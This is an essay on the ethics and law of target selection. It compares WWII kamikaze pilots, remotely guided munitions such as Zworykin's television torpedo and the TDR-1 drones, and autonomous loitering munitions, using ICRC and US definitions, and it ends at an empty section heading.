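# Kamikaze Attacks and Autonomous Loitering Munitions: The Ethics and Law of Who Chooses the Target

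## Kamikaze attacks, loitering munitions and autonomous weapons: what is being compared

A kamikaze attack was a Japanese air attack of 1944–45 in which the pilot deliberately crashed his aircraft into a ship, killing himself. It was one form of what the Japanese military called "special attack" (*tokkō*). A pilot who reached the enemy fleet chose which ship to hit. A loitering munition is an uncrewed flying weapon that waits over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then destroys itself by striking it. Most models, according to their makers, strike only when a person approves the target. Some need no approval and dive on the source when their sensors detect something that matches a stored description, such as the signal of a certain type of radar. People decide whether to launch such a munition, where to send it and what description to load, but nobody chooses the particular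 radar it hits.

Journalists often call loitering munitions "kamikaze drones", and the name has some basis, since both attacks use up a whole aircraft on a single target. But unlike the munition's user, the kamikaze pilot died in the attack. The pilot also chose his ship, while the user of the radar-hunting munition chose only a type of object. And one user can launch many such munitions, whereas each kamikaze aircraft needed its own pilot. Arguments about autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets from sensor data without further human intervention) mostly concern the choice of target, which is easy to confuse with the other differences. Comparing cases that differ in only one feature can show which of these differences matter morally and legally.

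### Selecting a target and engaging it

The term "loitering munition" does not specify who picks the target. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, define these weapons as expendable uncrewed aircraft that can use sensor data to hover over, detect and explode into targets. They catalogued 24 models, which at least 16 states had acquired between them, and found that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as needing an operator's authorisation for a strike. The weapon's software may propose the target, but the operator approves it, watches through a two-way data link, and can abort the strike if conditions change. It is harder to know how closely practice follows the advertising, because Bode and Watts worked from public material, and they say gaps in the data limit what anyone can conclude about the quality of human control.

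The American Switchblade is a remotely flown munition whose operator picks the target using a camera in its nose. According to Heather Penney's *Stop calling Switchblades ‘drones’*, the operator steers the weapon to the target area by data link and designates a target, and the weapon then guides itself into it. Engineers call this automatic final stage terminal guidance.

The two best-known definitions of an autonomous weapon both rest on this distinction between selecting and engaging. One comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the law of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapon systems as those that select and engage (apply force to) one or more targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when sensor readings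 of heat, shape, movement or a radio signal fit a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when or where. The definition includes mines, certain loitering munitions and the automatic close-in systems that shoot down incoming missiles. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that somebody has already defined.

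"Select" is a technical word here and implies no deliberation. A mine selects its victim in this sense when someone steps on it.

The United States uses nearly the same test. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It defines selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so a commander who sends out a munition to hit any tank of a given model has not selected a target under this definition. If the munition then finds and strikes one by itself, it is an autonomous weapon. If an operator picks the tank or the formation, and the weapon only tracks it, times the shot or homes in, the directive classes the weapon as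 semi-autonomous.

In practice the boundary can become unclear within minutes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether drones that then search the area for individual tanks are still carrying out the operator's selection, and the answer probably depends on what the software matches. The original choice arguably still holds if the software can follow those particular vehicles, but if it strikes anything nearby that looks like a tank, the commander has in effect chosen a class of target.

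The same weapon can also be used with or without a human choosing its targets. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The directive's wording ("can select") refers to what a weapon is able to do, but how its users operated it matters more when judging a particular strike.

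Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the approach that the ICRC and the Pentagon share the "standard view" and object that it covers too much. It includes landmines, combat dogs and, if a soldier is treated as one component of a larger military system, individual human beings. A kamikaze pilot and his aircraft would then count as an autonomous weapon, since after take-off they could select and engage a ship without further orders from headquarters. Restricting the term to artefacts avoids this odd result. The example still shows that independence from headquarters cannot be what worries people about autonomous weapons, because the pilot had it too. The difference is that no person, near or far, selects the autonomous munition's target.

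Some definitions are narrower. In its 2017 military doctrine, Britain reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". This definition was so narrow that Britain could say it had no such weapons, and Lundgren and Wood suspect that this was its purpose. The standard view has since gained support. In 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed on wording close to the American text, with the added condition that the attack results in loss of life. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the American text within 90 days.

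### The dispute over the label "kamikaze drone"

In October 2022, Russia was attacking Ukraine with Iranian-made Shahed-136 drones, which many headlines called kamikaze drones. The Asian American Journalists Association (AAJA) and Military Veterans in Journalism asked newsrooms to stop using the term. AAJA (2022) argued that it was inaccurate because it refers to pilots under orders to crash their own aircraft. Russell Midori, the president of the veterans' group, said that kamikaze attacks "have nothing to do with modern drone warfare". The word also calls up images of Japanese aggression in the Second World War, and AAJA feared that it would add to the racism and harassment that Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders had already faced during the coronavirus pandemic. It proposed "self-detonating drones" instead. Popular Science's *It’s time to stop using ‘kamikaze’ to describe the exploding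 drones* adds that "suicide drone", which some manufacturers also use, avoids the ethnic association but still wrongly implies a death, since nobody is on board.

Midori's remark goes a little far, since both attacks turn an aircraft into the warhead. The critics are plainly right about the pilot's death, but they don't address another problem with the word "kamikaze", which is that it describes the weapon's self-destruction and obscures who chose the target. A reader who knows what a kamikaze was may assume that someone is steering the drone, as the pilot steered his plane, or that the drone itself selects the target, as the pilot did. Either could be true of some weapon called a "kamikaze drone". The term "self-detonating drone" is no clearer about who chooses the target.

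The two critical texts differ on who or what aims the weapon. AAJA described the Russian drones as remotely piloted weapons that loiter until a person directs them into a target. Popular Science, writing about modern loitering munitions in general, said that a guidance system aims them, or "sometimes a remote operator". Only evidence about a particular model and how its users operated it can show which description fits.

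Penney objects to the label for a different reason. She thinks "drone" lumps weapons together with reusable aircraft, and that the confusion has distorted American export rules. She distinguishes munitions, which do their damage by destroying themselves, from uncrewed aircraft, which are meant to fly again. That distinction may be right for export control, but it is little help on the question of who chooses the target, because it puts the Switchblade, whose operator picks the target, in the same category as a munition that finds and attacks radars unaided.

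### Self-destruction without selection

A weapon can destroy itself on impact without selecting a target. The Kettering Bug, an American "aerial torpedo" of 1918 that never saw combat, is an early example. According to Popular Science, a gyroscope kept it on course for a predetermined distance, after which it shed its wings and its explosive-filled body fell to the ground. It could not detect a target and would have hit whatever lay at the end of its run.

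Many one-way attack drones (uncrewed aircraft that destroy themselves on impact) work on the same principle with far better navigation. A planner enters coordinates before launch, and the drone flies there and explodes. Under the ICRC's definition, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the place it strikes. In everyday speech people would call it autonomous, because it steers itself and may travel for hours without anyone touching the controls. The planner may still have chosen badly, by picking an apartment block or by relying on information that was out of date by the time the drone arrived.

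Autonomous weapons that don't destroy themselves are just as familiar. A warship's close-in defence gun can detect an incoming missile, fire at it without a human deciding on that shot, and be ready to fire at the next one. Autonomy and self-destruction are therefore separate properties, and an autonomous loitering munition has both.

### Four features that the word runs together

Apart from self-destruction, the label "kamikaze" blurs four features of an attack. The first and most important is the decision per strike, meaning a person's decision to hit a particular target, based on information about it. The second is the attacker's death. The third is the one-for-one ratio, which holds when each weapon needs its own person to choose its target. The fourth is whether anyone can call off the strike after launch.

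| Weapon | Decision per strike | Attacker dies | One-for-one | Power to call off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamikaze aircraft | Yes, by the pilot in the air | Yes | Yes | The pilot, until the last moments of the dive |
| Remotely flown munition | Yes, by an operator watching through its camera | No | Yes, while the weapon is in flight | The operator, if the link holds |
| Fixed-coordinate drone | Yes, by a planner before launch | No | No, one planner can program many | Only if the drone carries a radio link |
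| Autonomous loitering munition | No, a person sets the target profile and the area | No | No | Depends on the model |

With fixed-coordinate drones, one person can make a separate decision for each of many strikes. A planner can enter fifty sets of coordinates in an afternoon, and each entry is a decision about a particular place. But the planner's information dates from launch or earlier, whereas a kamikaze pilot could watch the ship until he hit it.

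Being able to call off a strike is also different from deciding on it. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons has a category for "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. These weapons need no human input to begin an attack, and the directive still counts them as autonomous. An operator who did not use the veto may have judged the target to be right, or may have been looking at another screen. In the second case, nobody made a decision about that target, although the operator could have prevented the strike.

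Some of these comparisons isolate a single difference better than others. A remotely flown munition differs from a kamikaze aircraft mainly in that the attacker does not die, so comparing them is a fair test of whether the death matters. An autonomous munition differs from a remotely flown one in lacking both a human decision for each strike and the one-for-one ratio. If the autonomous weapon seems worse, either difference could be the reason, and the fixed-coordinate drone, which lacks only the ratio, helps to separate the two.

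### The law of war in outline

The law of war applies the same three rules to all of these weapons, whether or not the attacker survives. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and it protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC treats warships and military radars as military objectives by nature, while a house or a lorry becomes one only through its use or purpose, which can change between a weapon's launch and its strike. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Striking a military radar may therefore be unlawful if it stands beside a crowded school. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the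 attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

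## What a kamikaze pilot chose and what others chose for him

By the time a kamikaze pilot saw an enemy ship, other people had created his unit, assigned him to it, and decided which waters he would search and what kinds of ship he should prefer. He or the leader of his small group still had to pick a particular ship. The pilot then had to aim the dive and judge whether conditions allowed an attack, often with little training, in poor light and under fire.

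### The orders before take-off

In October 1944 Vice Admiral Takijiro Onishi commanded the Japanese navy's First Air Fleet in the Philippines, where American carrier raids had left him with 40 working aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Most Difficult Antiaircraft Problem Yet Faced By the Fleet* reports that two dozen pilots volunteered for his first special attack unit on 19 October. Six days later a dozen pilots flying Zero fighters armed with bombs sank one American escort carrier and damaged several more.

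The commanders adopted the method for a practical reason. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey interrogated senior Japanese officers after the surrender, and its *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) describes air forces that by the summer of 1944 were taking catastrophic losses for negligible results. Their one remaining asset was their pilots' willingness to die. A pilot prepared to fly his plane into a ship needed little skill to hit it, provided he got past the fighters and the guns, and if enough planes attacked at once, some would get through. The shortage of skilled pilots was therefore part of the case for kamikaze attacks from the start, and it also limited how well the pilots could tell one ship from another.

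Commanders decided what kinds of ship to attack. *The Rhetoric of Kamikaze Manuals* (Ozaki, Hill and Duncan, 2020) translates a 1945 manual for the officers who ran special attack units. The manual's fourth paragraph requires the unit to sink, "without questioning", whatever types and sizes of ship the high-level commander has ordered. Japanese doctrine put aircraft carriers and troop transports first, according to the U.S. Navy's *Anti-Suicide Action Summary* (1945), a secret wartime study that drew on ships' action reports and a Japanese army manual.

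Commanders could have little information when they gave such orders. Air & Space Magazine's *Memoir of a Kamikaze Squadron Survivor*, an extract from a book by Hatsuho Naito, describes the decisions behind one mission on 21 March 1945. The weapon was the Ohka, a small piloted bomb that a twin-engined bomber carried to the target area and released. At 8.10 a.m., reconnaissance crews reported two groups of American warships 320 miles off Kyushu. One group had two carriers and apparently no fighters overhead. Vice Admiral Matome Ugaki and his staff concluded from this that an earlier attack had crippled the carriers. Ugaki ordered the mission, although his chief of staff asked whether to wait for another chance.

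After take-off, another reconnaissance crew found three groups of ships with seven carriers between them. Faulty fuel pumps forced many of the escorting fighters to turn back. Several staff officers wanted to recall the remaining aircraft, but Ugaki refused. About fifty American fighters met the formation 50 to 60 miles short of the fleet. The Japanese lost 160 men, including all fifteen Ohka pilots, none of whom had the chance to choose a ship. Ugaki had chosen the moment and the general target using a report that was hours old and badly understated the enemy's strength. He did not try to pick out a particular ship, and could not have done so from his underground operations room.

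### Choosing the ship and making the dive

People in the air made that choice. The officers' manual provided for a lead plane with a more experienced pilot, who located the targets. In the Philippines, a typical group had three kamikaze aircraft and two or three escorts. The Naval History and Heritage Command reports that when they found a fleet, they typically gathered just outside the range of the ships' larger guns for 10 to 15 minutes to select individual targets. This sometimes gave pursuing American fighters time to catch them.

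It is less clear who in the group made the final choice of target. The officers' manual allotted one plane to each target, and one of its diagrams, "Attack Assignments", shows a line from each aircraft to a ship. A leader who followed it would have assigned each pilot a ship. Whether the leader or the pilot chose, a person looked at particular ships and chose one for each aircraft to attack.

Attacks often departed from the plan. According to the U.S. Navy, pilots whose planes were damaged by gunfire or harassed by American fighters took whatever target was at hand. Ships already burning attracted more attackers, despite the rule of one plane per ship. Five planes hit the *Aaron Ward* on 3 May 1945.

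A second manual, for the pilots, covers the dive. Axell and Kase published excerpts in English in *Crashing bodily into a target is not easy* (2002). The pilot was to aim between the bridge and the funnels, or at an aircraft carrier's lifts, and to avoid the bridge tower or a gun turret. He was not to shut his eyes, even for a moment, before the collision. But American observers found that in many attacks the plane struck the bridge.

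The final dive usually began 1,500 to 2,000 yards from the ship. American gunners set their aiming computers for a speed of 350 knots, a deliberately high figure, at which a plane would cover 2,000 yards in about ten seconds. During the dive the pilot could follow a turning ship, which an ordinary bomb could not do after release. Some pilots used their control of the aircraft in ways no planner could have foreseen. On 4 May 1945 an old floatplane was chasing the destroyer *Morrison* with American fighters close behind. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-046-2*, the pilot landed in the ship's wake, so that the fighters overshot. He then taxied after the ship, took off again and crashed into one of its rear gun turrets, and the ship sank within minutes.

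### Turning back

Both manuals allowed a pilot to return to base. The pilots' manual allowed this if he could not find the target because of bad weather "or under other adverse circumstances", and told him, "Do not waste your life lightly." He should drop his bomb in a designated area and then land "jovially and without remorse". The officers' manual stated more drily that if weather or failure to find the target made return unavoidable, the airmen should not be disappointed and should prepare for the next attack with a stronger will.

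Ozaki and colleagues think this was the only discretion a pilot had, and that it merely delayed his death. They seem right about the purpose of the rule. But the pilots' manual allows a little more discretion than they suggest, since its English translation says the pilot "may decide" and "other adverse circumstances" could cover a lot. This wording is weak evidence because Ozaki and colleagues could not find the Japanese original and the translation has at least one mistake. The pilot was to recite three syllables before take-off, which the English version of Axell and Kase translates as "field", "ball" and "all right". Marc Carson, a former translator, has pointed out that together they mean "baseball field".

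The permission applied to a pilot who found no target. A pilot who found a ship but turned away because he thought it wrong to attack would have had to fit his decision under "other adverse circumstances" and explain himself on landing.

Some weapons gave the pilot no option to return. In *Divine Wind*, Manabe and Takatsuka write that the pilot of a Kaiten, a manned torpedo, had to destroy himself even if he missed, to keep the weapon secret. (Atsushi Takatsuka trained for special attacks and survived because the war ended first; Ryo Manabe interviewed him more than fifty years later.) An Ohka pilot could not return either once the bomber had released him. Pilots of ordinary aircraft could return if they had the fuel, but American records do not show how many did, because the main American count combines the planes that fighters shot down with those they turned back.

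### Hits, misses and deaths

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey counted 2,550 kamikaze missions between October 1944 and the end of the Okinawa campaign, which is the most widely quoted total. Of these, 475 (18.6 per cent) hit a ship or damaged one with a near miss. About 45 vessels sank, mostly destroyers and none larger than an escort carrier.

The U.S. Navy estimated that 1,100 aircraft set out on suicide attacks from February to May 1945. American fighters shot down or turned back about 500 of them. Another 420 missed under fire from the ships, and 180, or 17 per cent, hit. That figure excludes 78 near misses that did damage, and including them raises the success rate to about 23 per cent. The rate also depends heavily on whether it is calculated from all the planes that took off or only from those that reached the ships.

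| Count | Aircraft counted | Hits | Damaging near misses | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States Strategic Bombing Survey, October 1944 to end of Okinawa campaign | 2,550 missions | Not separated | Not separated | 475 (18.6%) |
| U.S. Navy, February–May 1945, all that set out | About 1,100 | 180 (17%) | 78 (7%) | 258 (23%) |
| U.S. Navy, February–May 1945, those that ships fired on | About 600 | 180 (30%) | 78 (13%) | 258 (43%) |
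| Naval History and Heritage Command, Philippines, those that appeared over ships | 364 | 115 (32%) | 56 (15%) | 171 (47%) |

These rates were high for the time. From October 1944 to April 1945, one suicide plane in 3.6 that came within range of a ship's guns hit a ship, compared with one conventional attacker in 37. The pilot's acceptance of death accounts for part of the difference. American commanders noted in April 1945 that anti-aircraft fire had previously driven off many attackers who wanted to live, but did not deter suicide pilots. Unless the gunners destroyed the plane or crippled its controls, it would almost certainly hit.

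None of these figures measures whether a pilot hit the ship he meant to hit, or whether he should have chosen a different one. A plane that struck a landing craft its pilot mistook for a cruiser counts as a success.

Estimates of the dead are less settled. Ozaki and colleagues, citing the journalist John Correll, put the loss at about 4,000 pilots in just over 2,500 sorties, while another common estimate is about 3,800. Manabe and Takatsuka give 2,370 aircraft, only half of them confirmed to have crash-dived. The totals probably differ because they are counts of different things. The Naval History and Heritage Command lists 650 aircraft used up in the Philippines, 1,500 in the mass raids off Okinawa and 400 in smaller attacks there. These total exactly 2,550, so the Survey's "missions" were probably single aircraft.

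Some aircraft carried more than one man. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-046-3*, a plane that attacked the destroyer escort *England* reportedly had two pilots. A historian must also decide whether to count the escorts and the crews of the bombers that carried Ohkas. For 21 March, that choice alone would have changed the count from 15 to as many as 160. Attacks continued after the Okinawa campaign, and people often also use "kamikaze" for the men in torpedoes and explosive boats. Counts of sorties, however, may include pilots who turned back and lived.

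Japanese commanders knew even less about the results at the time. The officers' manual warned that the outcome of an attack was often hard to confirm, and it assigned observation to the guide plane and the escorts. The pilot, who had seen the target most closely, was dead and could not report. The Survey found that inflated claims of heavy ships sunk misled the Japanese, who ignored their own technicians' advice that sinking large ships would take a heavier explosive charge.

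### How well the pilots told ships apart

Late in the war, new kamikaze pilots had 30 to 50 hours of flight training, while by mid-1944 an American navy pilot had about 300 hours before he joined a carrier squadron. The Naval History and Heritage Command describes the kamikaze pilots off Okinawa as poor at recognising ships, though even good pilots on both sides had trouble with this. The kamikaze pilots strongly tended to attack the first ships they saw, usually the destroyers and smaller craft that the Americans had stationed around the island as radar pickets to give early warning of raids.

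The American figures fit this account. Of 511 known crash attempts from February to May 1945, 193 were against destroyers and only 54 against aircraft carriers of all sizes, although carriers were a first priority in Japanese doctrine. But U.S. Navy analysts, writing in August 1945, explained the pattern differently. They thought destroyers were attacked so often because picket duty exposed them and because attackers found it hard to evade the fighters these ships directed. They also listed concentrated attacks on the pickets among the changes in Japanese tactics, which implies that these attacks were deliberate. They found that pilots "almost invariably" singled out a carrier when one was in the formation.

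Both accounts may be partly right. A carrier's flat deck is hard to mistake, so a barely trained pilot could probably pick one out if he got that far. Most didn't, and a pilot with fighters behind him had good reason to dive on the first warship he met. A pilot who attacked a destroyer instead of a carrier may therefore have misidentified it or deliberately settled for it, and the figures don't show which. The growing number of attacks at dusk, at dawn and at night must have made misidentification more likely.

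Neither kind of error mattered much legally, because any warship is a military objective and nearly every ship off Okinawa belonged to the invasion force. A pilot who could not tell one class of ship from another would still almost always have hit a lawful target. The low number of unlawful strikes on ships therefore reflects the setting at least as much as the pilots' judgement. Human choice did not guarantee restraint where protected people were present. During the raid of 4 May, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, some Japanese pilots machine-gunned survivors in the water, and others in crippled planes tried to crash into groups of them.

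### The hospital ship *Comfort*

On the evening of 28 April 1945, the American hospital ship *Comfort* was about 50 miles south-east of Okinawa, heading for Saipan with a full load of wounded. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-045-2* gives the most detailed account of the attack. The ship was fully lit and marked with large red crosses, and the moon was full. At 8.41 a Japanese plane passed close by at mast height, circled once and dived into the middle of the ship, breaking through three decks into the operating area. The crash killed 30 people, including six army nurses and seven patients, and wounded 48.

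American officers immediately concluded that the pilot had meant to hit the hospital ship. Two days later, The Pittsburgh Press' *Suicide plane hits U.S. hospital ship* (1945) carried a dispatch from Vice Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner's flagship reporting that there was no doubt. The later official history is more cautious, citing "some evidence, and a lot of speculation" that the strike was deliberate retaliation.

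The suspected motive was the loss of the *Awa Maru*. Japan had declared the ship a relief vessel under Red Cross protection and given the Allies its route. On 1 April the American submarine *Queenfish* sank it in dense fog, killing all but one of the 2,004 people aboard. The submarine's captain had mistaken it for a destroyer, and a court-martial later found him guilty of negligence. On 9 April Radio Tokyo announced that Japan was "justified in bombing hospital ships" because they returned wounded men to the front. Japanese planes also attacked two other American hospital ships off Okinawa that month. A document the Americans recovered from the body of the pilot who hit the *Comfort* listed American ships in the area, including two hospital ships.

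The pilot died, so nobody could ask him whether he knew what he was hitting or whether anyone had told him to hit it. He very probably knew. A pilot with poor recognition skills might confuse a destroyer with a cruiser, but this ship was lit up and marked with crosses under a full moon, and he had already flown past it at close range. The evidence for an order is much weaker. The broadcast offered a justification but did not instruct any unit to attack, and a list of ships might have been meant to identify hospital ships as targets or simply to record which ships were there.

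Three hours earlier, another kamikaze pilot had hit the evacuation transport *Pinkney* off the Okinawa beaches, and sixteen patients died in the first explosion. The *Pinkney* was armed, carried troops to a landing and wounded men away from it, and did not have the legal protection of a hospital ship. The two attacks were much the same for the patients, but the *Pinkney*'s attacker could have chosen it as a military transport, whereas the pilot who struck the *Comfort* had every visible sign that he should leave it alone.

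### Volunteers, pressure and orders

Manabe and Takatsuka describe a recruitment process for suicide missions that became steadily less voluntary. The commander of the first 24 pilots asked them himself, and none refused. Recruiters later came to Takatsuka's training course to find men for the Kaiten. They sent almost everyone except the students out of the room and gave each student a slip of paper and five minutes to respond. A double circle meant he wanted to join, a single circle left the decision to his commanders, and a blank meant he wished to remain an airman. The recruiters excluded eldest sons and only children and took roughly one applicant in ten.

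Formally, this was a choice, and a student could decline without the others seeing. But it came after considerable pressure. The military had pushed local officials to make each school supply a set number of recruits, and Takatsuka's school had responded by requiring everyone to "volunteer" for service. He also remembered rivalry among boys of seventeen and eighteen, who felt superior when an officer picked them. By the spring of 1945, he said, selection had become "less voluntary", and if a pilot fell ill, the next man in line flew in his place.

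Historians disagree about how willing the pilots were. Ozaki and colleagues cite George Feifer's history of the Okinawa battle, in which most pilots were volunteers and willing men outnumbered the available planes by two to one. They also cite *Kamikaze Diaries* (2006), anthropologist Emiko Ohnuki-Tierney's study of student soldiers' diaries. She describes brutal discipline, patriotism that faded during training, and officers who sometimes sent men they disliked while holding back the sons of prominent families. A soldier who disobeyed risked summary execution, and his family could suffer too. Three months before his last flight, one pilot wrote that his wish to die for the emperor was not genuine, but "it is decided for me that I die for the emperor".

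These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Feifer's ratio measures how many men put themselves forward, whether because they believed in the cause, because their friends had done so or because they were afraid to refuse. The diaries come from university students, who may have been more doubtful than the teenagers in Takatsuka's course, and Takatsuka was recalling events from more than half a century earlier. Still, both the testimony and the diaries suggest that by 1945 many pilots had consented only in the sense that they accepted something they saw no way to escape. Ozaki and colleagues know of no documented case of a pilot defying his orders, though they acknowledge that some may have missed their targets on purpose.

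Commanders could also use the men's earlier consent as a reason not to let them turn back. When his staff asked him to recall the Ohka mission, which now had little chance of success, Ugaki said that he could not bring the pilots back "after they have made up their minds to die".

### Consent to die and the choice of a target

Whether a pilot freely agreed to die is separate from whether he chose his target. A man who flew only because he feared for his family could still choose which of several ships to hit, while a group's leader might assign an eager volunteer his ship. In most wars, the state similarly compels conscripts to fight, but they still decide, moment by moment, where to aim. Coercion may reduce a pilot's blame for taking part, but it does much less to excuse a strike on a ship he could see was a hospital, unless somebody had ordered that particular strike.

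Arguably, even the choice of ship was hardly the pilot's own. The Naval History and Heritage Command calls the planes "human guided missiles" and says they had the advantage of "terminal human guidance". On this view, commanders used a man because they had no machine that could steer into a moving ship. Ozaki and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the manuals, which include diagrams that reduce the pilot's death to a simple triangle of height, distance and angle. They argue that agency lay chiefly with the commanders and the people who wrote the manuals.

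The Ohka fits this description best. A bomber crew carried the pilot towards the enemy and released him once they had confirmed a target, and his task was to steer. The craft was hard to fly, so pilots often missed. Of the thirteen Ohkas that American observers saw in flight, only four hit a ship.

The comparison with a guidance device is hard to rebut as a criticism of how commanders treated these men, but it is a less accurate description of what an ordinary kamikaze pilot did. His superiors told him to prefer carriers and transports. He or his leader then had to find ships, decide which of them fitted the order, and choose another target if none did. He could turn back in bad weather. The manuals also contained passages meant to quiet his doubts, which would have been pointless if he could not act on them.

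The commander's position was closer to that of someone who launches an autonomous weapon, since an order to sink carriers in a certain stretch of sea specifies only a type of target and an area. But another person, the pilot, then chose which ship to attack when he had it in front of him.

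## Remotely flown munitions: a person still chooses but does not die

An operator who flies a munition by television can choose a target and correct the aim until impact, as a kamikaze pilot did, but he does it from a distance and survives. An engineer in America planned such a weapon ten years before the first kamikaze unit flew, trying to match Japanese suicide pilots he had read about in the newspapers.

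### Zworykin's flying torpedo

On 25 April 1934 Vladimir Zworykin, a television engineer at the Radio Corporation of America, sent the company's president, David Sarnoff, a memorandum titled "Flying Torpedo with an Electric Eye", which RCA (1946) printed in full. Zworykin wrote that bombers had to come close to their targets, within reach of anti-aircraft guns. Radio-controlled planes could already carry explosives, but they became ineffective once the controller lost sight of them, so the controller had to come close too. Zworykin thought the Japanese had evidently found the solution, since newspapers reported that they had organised a "Suicide Corps" to control surface and aerial torpedoes. "We hardly can expect to introduce such methods in this country," he wrote, and he proposed using a camera to get practically the same results.

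Zworykin's torpedo was a small glider. A plane would release it near the target and stay above the range of the guns. A camera in the glider would transmit a coarse picture of 90 lines to an operator in the plane, who would keep a cross-wire on the target while his radio signals moved the rudder and elevators. This picture would be enough because the target would grow larger as the glider approached, which would also make the aim most accurate just before impact. Zworykin called this "an entirely new principle in ballistics", because until then nobody could control a projectile after releasing it. If the glider was about to miss, the operator could fly it through a loop and try again while it still had speed.

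Zworykin estimated that the camera, radio, generator and automatic pilot would weigh 140 pounds, and pointed out that this was less than one pilot weighed. The whole torpedo would weigh 560 pounds, including 300 pounds of explosives, and an ordinary bomber could carry four. He was treating the suicide pilot as guidance equipment and offering a lighter substitute. This took the man off the torpedo, but a person still had to look at the target and aim at it. The optional automatic pilot would hold the gliding torpedo on course through cloud, and the operator would bring the cross-wire onto the target once it came into view.

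Sarnoff claimed in 1946 that Zworykin had foreseen the kamikaze threat. That is generous, because Zworykin thought he was describing something that already existed, though it almost certainly did not. The first kamikaze unit was formed in October 1944, and manned torpedoes were hardly older. According to the online archive ibiblio, they were proposed in 1943, and the design that the navy approved in early 1944 at first gave the operator a means of survival.

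Nobody has established which newspaper reports Zworykin had read. An undated article in Time describes the Japanese navy quietly seeking volunteers for a "human torpedo" because it was tired of wasting torpedoes that cost more than $5,000 each. If Time printed this before April 1934, it could be one of the reports. FCCJ's *blown out proportion*, an article from the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan, describes another possible source. During fighting in China, probably near Shanghai in 1932, two three-man Japanese teams carried explosive tubes called bangalore torpedoes into the enemy's barbed wire, and one team did not come back. The army made newspapers report that the three missing men had gone on a suicide mission. A story about suicidal soldiers with "torpedoes" could easily have become one about a Suicide Corps by the time it reached New Jersey, though this is a guess.

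The idea of the television plane also predated the memorandum. Geographical Imaginations' *The radio-controlled television plane* traces a television plane to the American magazine *The Experimenter* in 1924. Zworykin had an advantage because his laboratory had already developed the camera.

### The American assault drones of 1944

The US Navy heard Zworykin's proposal in 1937 and declined to fund it, but changed its mind two years later. Chandler (2014), in *Drone Flight and Failure*, a history of early American uncrewed aircraft, describes a test in August 1941 in which operators made about fifty simulated torpedo runs by television, all but three of them satisfactory. Eight days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Captain Oscar Smith, who did not know of this secret work, urged the navy to build something similar. "We need no suicide squad," he wrote, because radio control would provide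 "a suicide pilot who will not falter". He also liked that such a pilot would obey every order from the controlling plane, where the person choosing the target would sit.

This programme produced the TDR-1, a cheap aircraft with a 2,000-pound bomb and a camera in its nose. According to David Hambling's book *Swarm Troopers*, quoted on the blog Isegoria, engineers had cut the television set's weight from over 300 pounds to 97, but the operator had to sit under a black cloth to see the green five-inch screen in daylight. In a trial off Guadalcanal on 30 July 1944, four drones attacked a beached Japanese freighter while their control planes stayed seven miles away, and two of the drones hit it.

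A naval unit then launched 46 of the drones against Japanese positions in the South Pacific between 27 September and 26 October 1944. The campaign ended one day after the first kamikaze unit sank an escort carrier, so for a short time both sides were crashing aircraft into targets under a person's continuous control. Twenty-nine of the American drones detonated. Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and atomic bombs* counts all 29 as having destroyed their targets, but Chandler gives reasons for caution. Two struck a lighthouse, and six hit a beached ship that the Japanese were using as an anti-aircraft position. The other strikes were hard to evaluate, mostly because the operators could barely see the target on the screen or could not see it at all.

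James Hall remembered one drone strike for the rest of his life. He was at the television controls on 15 October 1944 when, according to his memoir *American Kamikaze* (1984), a control fault made the drone veer at the last moment and crash almost exactly in the middle of the red cross on a hospital's white roof. He recalled the cross growing on the screen while the stick and rudder controls did nothing. The official record attributes the crash to television failure, places it "at the south end of Hospital Ridge", and does not mention a building. What happened is uncertain, because Hall was writing forty years later and the record contradicts him on the cause. Unlike the pilot who hit the hospital ship *Comfort* six months later, Hall survived to give his account.

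In Europe the Americans tried the same method with worn-out B-17 bombers, each carrying 12,000 pounds of explosives. A pilot had to take off in the bomber and parachute out before the controllers took over, and two men, Joseph Kennedy and Wilford Willy, died when their load exploded early. On 3 September 1944 controllers guided one of these bombers towards the German island of Helgoland. An American who watched the television picture recalled seeing trees, streetcars and hundreds of enemy personnel running for cover, and said that the control pilot flew the plane "as if he were in it". But according to the army's summary of the mission, the operator had a poor picture, mistook a breakwater on neighbouring Dune Island for Helgoland, and lost the picture entirely eight seconds before impact. The bomber came down near a barracks on the wrong island. One of twelve such missions under television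 control hit its intended target.

In each of these attacks, someone decided on every strike. At Helgoland that decision was based on wrong information, and the vivid picture seems to have kept at least one of the men watching from noticing.

### Switchblades and first-person-view drones

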